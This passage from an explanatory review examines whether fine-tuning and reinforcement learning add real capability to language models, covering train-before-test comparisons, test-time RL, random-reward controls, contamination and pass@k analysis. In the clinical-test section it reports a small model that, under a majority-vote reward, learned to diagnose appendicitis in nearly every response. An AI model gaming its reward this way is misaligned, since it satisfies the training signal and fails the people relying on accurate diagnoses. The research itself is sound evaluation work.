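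A model that trained with more computing power usually scores higher, so the researchers had to compare older and newer models at equal compute. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
- c_e is the point on the log-compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
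- α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log compute beyond that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions.
- ε is random noise.

Before any practice, θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, so newer models led by about 7 and 19 points. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the data for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Afterwards, the magnitude of θ was 0.005 on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, and many of them had started at chance level.

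The MMLU estimate does not seem to depend much on whether the training settings happened to suit the older models. When the researchers chose the best of five learning rates for each newer model and left the older models' rates unchanged, the estimate moved only from −0.005 to +0.005. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction also made little difference. The GSM8K estimate is less precise than it looks. In a second version of the analysis, the remaining difference was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.032, so the data are still compatible with a real advantage of about six points for either group.

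The newest of these models dates from June 2024, and both tests are now too easy for the leading models, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The method still works for any model whose weights a researcher can train.

### Creating the gap and removing it

To check the method, the researchers deliberately created a gap by fine-tuning a copy of each older model for one pass over the practice data. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After the copies and originals both went through the full practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

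This experiment shows that practice can produce a gap of the right size, but not that it produced the gap between older and newer models. Better evidence comes from changing the format of the questions. In the standard versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a common-sense test), the prompt doesn't list the options. The testing program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. In MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues converted each test to the other format. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

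| Test | As text completion | As multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Both formats use the same questions and require the same knowledge, so if newer models had memorised the answers, one would expect them to have at least some advantage in text completion too. The simplest explanation is that newer models are better at picking a letter from a list, which small models do badly, often choosing A whatever the question. The gap on MMLU disappears in the text-completion format without any fine-tuning, so this result is also hard to dispute by arguing that practice changes the models. There is no comparable result for GSM8K, so the evidence there comes from fine-tuning alone.

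Equal practice removed most or all of the gap on some harder tests but less of it on others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap fell from 1.4 points to 0.2, and on the MuSR mysteries it fell from 1.5 to zero. But it remained statistically significant on MMLU-Pro, where it fell from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest level of MATH, where it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and the models had practised mainly on questions with four. When the researchers discarded six wrong options from each question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining gap on MATH may also reflect a mismatch between practice and test, since MATH problems contain much more mathematical notation than the practice data did. Or the newer models may be better at hard mathematics. Any remaining gap could be attributed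 to too little practice or poorly matched practice, and the method provides no independent way to tell when the models have had enough.

Practice also changed how ability appeared to grow with scale. Without it, the older models began to do better than chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of the Pythia-6.9B model. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia-410M. So some of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge at large scale was probably due to models learning to answer multiple-choice questions only at that scale.

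### Whether different tests then agree

If unequal preparation distorts scores, equal preparation should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They say the resulting rankings compare "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation.

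Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking the models. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it, which means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before practice and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a much lighter form of practice, raised the average only to 0.61.

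Much of this agreement comes from differences in model size. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones at nearly everything once format is no longer a factor. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, and among those with 9 to 10 billion, from 0.15 to 0.43. Someone choosing between two models of similar size would still find that different benchmarks rank them differently.

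The same caution applies to the study's statistical analysis of the scores, in which a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation after practice, up from 70%. That factor rises with pretraining compute, as general capability would be expected to, but it describes differences between models. As the first section explained, such differences can't show what happens when further training raises one model's score.

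Zhang and colleagues also considered whether fine-tuning had created the agreement. Before any practice, they measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text from 2025, written after all the models came out. The results agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice (τ = 0.78). So the practice can't have created the order of the base models, although size probably explains much of this agreement too.

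One comparison in their results does concern training, because it pairs 24 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base model scored higher on the common factor in 17 of the 24 pairs, usually by a little. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores when researchers test models without extra practice, but in these pairs it gave no general advantage once both models had the same practice. However, most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice and would not detect improvement in writing a long solution or holding a conversation.

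### Practising on the test without its answers

Practice by SFT has a practical drawback, which is that the result depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some tests, such as AIME, have no official training questions at all. Wang and Heckel therefore replaced SFT with two stages of RL that need almost no labelled data:

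1. The model practises on one question with a known answer. It writes 32 attempts per round, and GRPO makes the correct ones more likely. This stage is meant to teach the form of the task.
2. The model practises on the test questions without their answers. For each question it again writes 32 attempts. The most common final answer counts as correct, and the attempts that gave it earn the reward.

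The researchers then score the model on those questions against the true answers.

Suppose 13 of the 32 attempts at a question reach the right answer, and the others are scattered over many wrong ones. The right answer wins the majority vote, and training makes the model give it more often, so accuracy on that question climbs from about 40% towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. The second stage thus makes the model more consistent without any information about which answers are right.

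Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other groups had fine-tuned from it, most of them with RL. In the published scores, the fine-tuned models led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model went through the two stages, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of its fine-tuned versions. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four sets of competition problems.

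The 27-point figure probably overstates the original gap. It comes from other groups' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. The first section described how published scores for starting models are often too low. A further experiment with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters also suggests a mismatch:

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after practice |
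| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| RL-trained version | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The RL-trained version scored lower after practice than before. Either the practice harmed it or the two sets of scores come from different testing conditions, so removing unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the change in the gap. The comparison after practice is more trustworthy because it uses the same procedure for both models. In that comparison, the RL-trained version still leads by about 6 points on MATH500, so part of the original gain remains in this case.

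DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the clear exception among the Qwen models, since it kept its lead after practice. It was trained by SFT on reasoning written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Models of this type tend to write long solutions, so the limit on answer length, if it mattered, would have lowered its score. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that remains after all models get the same practice. That fits the result for OpenThinker, whose gain from a teacher's reasoning also held up on newer AIME questions. The amount of training could also explain the lead, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill may have been trained far more than the other variants.

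Because the models practise on the test questions, they might fit them individually. To check, Wang and Heckel had the models practise on 250 of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other 250. Scores on the two halves were nearly equal. This rules out fitting to individual questions during practice, but not contamination from pretraining, which could affect both halves alike.

### A clinical test

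Wang and Heckel also tried the method on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports and must name which of four conditions the patient has. The benchmark has no training set, and making one would require clinicians. The researchers used one labelled case of each condition for the first stage and the remaining cases, without labels, for the second.

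Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the level of the human doctors in an earlier study. Gemma-3-1B started below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable. MedGemma's gain is harder to interpret. At 69.4%, it must already have been giving most answers in the required form, so the extra 17 points may come from more consistent diagnosis as well as better formatting.

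One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, needed the labelled cases. Without them, it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. A majority vote rewards agreement among a model's responses, and always giving the same answer produces perfect agreement.

These results are good evidence that direct testing can underestimate a model. They are weaker evidence on whether gains from earlier training are real, because the experiment doesn't compare a base model with a version already fine-tuned for diagnosis.

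### What the practice itself teaches

Wang and Heckel infer from the mathematics results that many reported gains from SFT and RL are artefacts of task familiarity. That inference holds only if the practice removes unfamiliarity and does little else. But their practice consists of 100 rounds of RL on one mathematics problem, followed by 300 rounds on mathematics problems from the test. Most of the fine-tuned models also owe their scores to RL on mathematics problems, so the practice gives the base model a small amount of the training whose effect is in question. If the base and fine-tuned models then score the same, RL may have taught only the format, but it may equally have produced a real improvement quickly, with further RL adding little.

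Wang and colleagues found that training on one problem helped as much as training on 1,209. This makes the second possibility a serious one, because the first stage of practice is a short version of their training method. One of the fine-tuned models in Wang and Heckel's comparison was trained on those 1,209 problems, so its lead was bound to shrink once the base model had trained in much the same way.

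RL on one problem also appears to do more than teach a format. When Wang and colleagues trained on one of the best problems, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A model should learn where to put its answer much sooner than that. Wang and Heckel's practice was shorter, so this result doesn't show how much their base model learned beyond the format. Still, 300 rounds of majority voting gave it ample opportunity to learn more.

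Part of this objection has a good reply. Apart from one labelled problem, the practice contains no information about which answers are correct, so it can hardly have taught the base model much new mathematics. The model must already have been able to find most of the answers, at least some of the time. This is evidence that the practice elicited existing ability, which differs from making the model familiar with a test. A model that solves a problem in 13 attempts out of 32 is less useful than one that solves it every time, even if both follow the format perfectly. Whether longer RL also adds solutions that the base model could never find is a separate dispute, which depends on counting successes over many attempts.

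The experiment does show that a short, cheap course of RL could give the model nearly everything that most of these training recipes gave it. Whatever the gain consists of, developers need to know this when deciding whether a recipe is worth its cost.

The objection is stronger when the practice is SFT. The 600,000 mathematics problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used came partly from MetaMathQA, which was made by rewriting training questions from GSM8K and MATH. An older model trained on so many solved problems probably learns something about solving them. Similarly, if two school classes score the same after a year of arithmetic lessons, the class that started ahead may have known more arithmetic, rather than just having better exam technique. The objection is weaker for the MMLU result, because the practice questions came from other benchmarks and the gap also vanished without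 practice. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that the choice between SFT and RL doesn't settle whether training brings out an old ability or adds a new one.

Ideally one would measure how much the practice taught. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for training on labelled examples. Before each training step, they record the model's loss on the next example, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these losses minus what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

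EDL = Σℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. Suppose two models each practise on 1,000 four-option questions, and both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, which is pure guessing, and end at 0.5. If one stays at 2 bits for the first 20 questions and then drops straight to 0.5, its EDL is 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. If the other improves steadily to the end, its EDL is about 750 bits. The second model has absorbed far more from the practice, so it is more likely to have learned something new.

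Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot make this distinction, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same accuracy before training. They also describe format learning as a brief early phase, separate from acquiring a capability. Their paper develops the theory on toy examples, one of which shows why a low total should be interpreted cautiously: a single training example can sometimes resolve a great deal of uncertainty about the underlying rule. The measure would need adapting to RL, where the model learns from its own attempts and has no fixed answers to encode.

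Simpler controls are available in the meantime. Researchers could have the base model and its fine-tuned version practise on MATH500, then test both on mathematics in a different form, such as finding errors in proofs. If the fine-tuned version still scores higher, its longer training gave it something that the practice did not. They could also vary the amount of practice and see whether the gap closes within the first few rounds, as it should if the base model lacks only the format. Or they could run the same RL procedure with a reward that carries no information about which answers are right.

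## Training with random or wrong rewards as a control

Training with random rewards serves the same purpose in RL as a placebo in a medical trial, where patients often improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Researchers keep the model, the training problems and the number of updates the same, but reward answers at random instead of checking them. If the model still improves as much as it does with a proper check, the gain can't come from learning which answers are correct.

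Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control and several milder ones in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH500, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
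| Incorrect label | matching a majority answer that the answer key marks as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format only | putting any answer in the box the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

Only the last two rewards are placebos. A majority vote is often right, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close enough to the truth to reward reasoning that is mostly sound.

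The 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards may not measure how much the model gained from learning what is correct. The two rewards changed the model in different ways, as the next part describes, so some of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards may have a different cause when the rewards are correct.

Gains without correct rewards were much smaller on newer questions and in other model families. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only with correct ones. Shao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a single training problem on other model families and, with few exceptions, found no large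 gains.

### A habit of writing Python

The proposed explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its MATH500 answers even though it couldn't run the code. It also wrote the code's output itself, sometimes very accurately. When asked for the distance between two points, it gave √117 correctly to more than a dozen decimal places. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained Python and 28.0% of the time when they didn't.

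With every spurious reward (one unrelated to correctness), the share of answers containing Python rose to about 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in prose. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions where the model had switched from prose to Python.

An experiment without training supports this account. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only a model that is good at it. Using Python does not explain all the gains, however. When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the format-only reward stopped helping, but incorrect labels raised the MATH500 score as much as before.

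### How a coin toss can favour a habit

GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so under random rewards the upward and downward updates should cancel. Shao and colleagues think clipping, the rule that limits the size of each update, keeps them from cancelling completely. For every token, the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one. Once this ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it further out but still counts those that would push it back.

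Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give a numerical example of clipping. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it back up after a fall. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pulls it back from both. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

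Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But that calculation ignores the direction of the updates, and a small bias from clipping can add up under random rewards because the ordinary updates largely cancel out.

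Their experiments are a better objection, because the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without clipping, but they also saw individual runs improve or worsen by chance. Both sets of results would make sense if training with random rewards is a random walk. A model that can easily improve a lot will sometimes do so by chance, and Shao and colleagues report that runs that reached high accuracy stayed there.

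The effect of random rewards also depends on the RL algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that RLOO and REBEL left performance largely unchanged under random rewards and improved it only with correct ones. Under random rewards, GRPO and the related algorithm PPO could raise or lower performance considerably.

Chen, Li and colleagues offer model strength as an alternative explanation, because a coin-toss reward does less damage when most attempts are correct. In a group of G attempts of which n are correct, the correct attempts together lose an expected n(G − n)/G of credit. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. However, this is all the credit an accurate reward would have given them, so on average they receive none. The formula can explain why a strong model's training is steadier, but not why its score rises.

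### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely outputs, but they think those outputs are memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and had them generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced none.

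This is strong evidence that the model's pretraining data included MATH500 questions. The evidence that it memorised the answers is weaker. It answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly, but it could have done so by restoring the missing text and then solving the problem.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model can't have seen. One of the shorter ones is 45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², or about 8586.0004. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300 more of the same length. Correct rewards raised the score steadily, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination explains the MATH500 result, because random rewards should have helped here too if strong mathematical ability were the reason.

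That conclusion requires the two tests to differ only in contamination. But long sums may leave less to gain from a change of approach, since the model has to do the arithmetic itself whether it writes prose or Python. The comparison between rewards was also uneven, because the correct reward was a graded score for how close the answer came, which gives more guidance than the usual right-or-wrong score.

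Results on another benchmark, MinervaMath, suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.37% of the benchmark's 272 problems, about as few as Llama did. Yet Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that spurious rewards changed the model's scores most on MinervaMath and MATH500. So spurious rewards can change scores substantially even on a benchmark where the model shows hardly any sign of having memorised the questions.

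Yan and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation, based on the model's internal workings. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the correct MATH500 answers became more predictable to Qwen and the full text less so, whereas both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo. They traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons there. However, they treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This would include any question the model had learned to solve by switching to Python, so the analysis can't separate recall from a better method.

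The two explanations are compatible on most points. In both, the random reward gives the model no information about correctness, and the improvement comes from something learned in pretraining, which clipping can amplify. The model's habit of using Python may even come from exposure to benchmark problems. Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recall of stored answers can't explain, but stopped using Python when they retold a question with a different story. The model seems to have memorised a method that it uses when the wording is familiar.

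Researchers still dispute how much of the MATH500 gain comes from stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. There is less disagreement about whether the gains from random rewards show improved capability. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

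### Labels that were not all wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the supposedly incorrect labels that Shao's group had used and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the marking program had rejected a right answer written in a different form. After removing these labels, they retrained the same Qwen model. On MATH500, it scored 9 points below a model trained on correct labels and no higher than one trained on format alone. The gain from truly wrong labels may therefore come from little more than learning to format an answer.

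They also report that random labels pushed the model below its starting score. They gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its "correct" answer, so only the rare attempt that matched it was rewarded. This result need not conflict with the coin-toss result, because a coin toss rewards half of all attempts whatever they contain.

### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

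The contrast between Qwen and other families depends on the stage of training and the task. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied random rewards to saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems that can't have leaked into its training data. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. For copies saved after the developers switched to a curated mixture that included task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also made large gains. *Mirage or Method?* similarly attributes such surprising RL results to whether the starting model is already strong on the task.

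One experiment replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. One version kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. With that instruction, the best of 32 runs raised the score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without it, no score rose above 23%. The training contained no problems to solve and no information about right answers, so the model can only have become more likely to use abilities and formats that the instruction already elicited.

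The largest numbers in this study can mislead because they come from the best runs. In one comparison, two copies of OLMo 2 trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. The more advanced copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also brings back information about the correct answers, which the random rewards were meant to remove. With a different set of responses, the average gain was 13.7 points, which is better evidence of a real effect.

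### What the control needs

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards as a routine diagnostic control, along with tests on diverse model families. A single run with spurious rewards on one Qwen model would show little, because the result depends so heavily on how the starting model was prompted. Chandak and colleagues list *Spurious Rewards* among the papers that under-reported the starting model's score. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text used as a prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Measured from that higher score, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to about 2, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to about 10. As with the gain from a single training problem, the real figures may be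 higher, so every version of the model needs to be tested with the same set of prompts, including the best one found for the starting model.

Alongside the random-reward run, researchers should do a format-only run, which rewards correctly formatted answers whether or not they are right. Unlike random rewards, this consistently reinforces proper formatting, so it shows how much of the gain formatting alone can produce. Researchers should repeat the run for each kind of reward several times and report the average.

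The test should consist of questions that are newer than the model or freshly generated, and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Reward during training can't replace this test. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained models on a number puzzle and, every ten steps, discarded all but the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix. These models earned clearly less reward in training than normally trained ones but did almost as well on the test. The researchers infer that ordinary RL partly overfits its training problems. Repeatedly discarding changes may also have lowered the training reward directly, and scoring both finished models on the training problems would help settle whether it did.

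This control requires several model families because random or wrong rewards may raise scores in one family but not in another. When they don't raise a model's score, as with OLMo 2 on MATH500, a gain from correct rewards must depend on the information in those rewards. Even then, the model may have learned only to choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

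## Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

A model can score higher on a single attempt by becoming more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without becoming able to solve new ones. To find out which problems the starting model can solve, researchers let it try each one many times and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

### The measure

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will therefore solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time, since 0.99²⁵⁶ is about 0.08.

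In practice nobody knows p, and making just k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers make a larger number of attempts n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets one right. Three of the six ways to pick two attempts miss the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The formula gives the right value on average, but when k equals n it can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, which makes the last point on a pass@k curve the least precise.

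The pass@k curve can show differences between models that have the same pass@1. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 10%. One always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves every problem a tenth of the time. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model still scores 10% and the second scores almost 100%.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew these curves for a range of open models before and after RL. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on larger benchmarks such as MATH500, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another American competition.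 Each base model got the same prompt as its RL-trained version, without worked examples.

The RL-trained models led on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two stronger RL-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with a single attempt but also lost their lead as attempts increased. The same happened in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

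Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and holding out another 821. These are the results for GRPO, in percent:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
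| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Coverage, meaning pass@k at a large k, hardly changed in the first 150 steps. The held-out figure fell by 0.8 points, and its standard error is about 1.6. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three finished marginally above the base model on the held-out problems and all six did on MATH500. So coverage does not fall as consistently as the paper's summary suggests, but by 450 steps the loss is too large to dismiss as noise.

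The table also shows the model fitting its training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on those problems and by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. Chen and colleagues found almost no such difference when they trained models on the test itself, so their result may not hold for longer RL training.

Two models with equal totals could still have solved different problems, so the researchers compared some results problem by problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On 51 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

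They then tested whether the base model would be likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. But an average can hide a few unlikely tokens. If the base model gives 960 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability near 1 and the other 40 a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is only about 1.1, yet the chance of writing exactly that solution is about 10⁻⁴⁰. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model can solve the problem. It may still be able to, since any particular long text is improbable and the model could write a different solution.

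DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training, called distillation, can add new reasoning patterns, while current RL does not. However, their comparison doesn't control for the amount or content of the training data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill also kept its lead after Wang and Heckel gave all their models equal practice, but that comparison has the same limitation.

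### From crossing curves to "no new capability"

The curves support the claim that RL added no new capability only in combination with several assumptions. The full argument runs as follows:

1. A model is able to solve a problem if it succeeds at least once in some affordable number of attempts.
2. A right answer, or a program that passes its tests, is a real solution and not a lucky guess.
3. At large k, the base model solves nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solves.
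4. If RL had added a new capability, the trained model would solve some of the benchmark problems that the base model can't.
5. Therefore RL added no new capability.

The fourth step needs a benchmark with room for improvement. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, which leaves 19 that could reveal a new capability. The step also needs training problems from which the model could have learned something new. A 32-billion-parameter model, for example, has little left to learn from GSM8K's school word problems.

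Even if every step holds, the conclusion covers only the models and training runs in the study, and none of those models has more than 32 billion parameters. On the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the researchers deny having claimed that RL can't take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, and say that larger models and more training data could change the result. But on the same page they describe the findings as "proving" that RL makes sampling more efficient but doesn't improve the capacity to reason, which is a much stronger claim than their denial allows.

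### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses are a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing uniformly at random would find the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, so their rate could be higher or lower, but guessing probably helps the base model more than the RL-trained one because the base model's answers are more varied. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a small base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, compared with 8.0 after RL.

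Yue and colleagues give three replies to the objection that correct answers may be lucky guesses. First, guesswork is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests, and the curves cross in programming too. Second, many MATH500 answers contain roots or fractions, which are hard to guess. Third, they read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with fewer than 5% of attempts correct. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

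Even careful readers can miss errors. The paper prints two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds the four ownership totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. A lenient marker might accept the solution because the method is sound, but the model got the answer partly by luck.

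*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, to try to exclude such cases. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, using a separate 8-billion-parameter model to check each solution several times.

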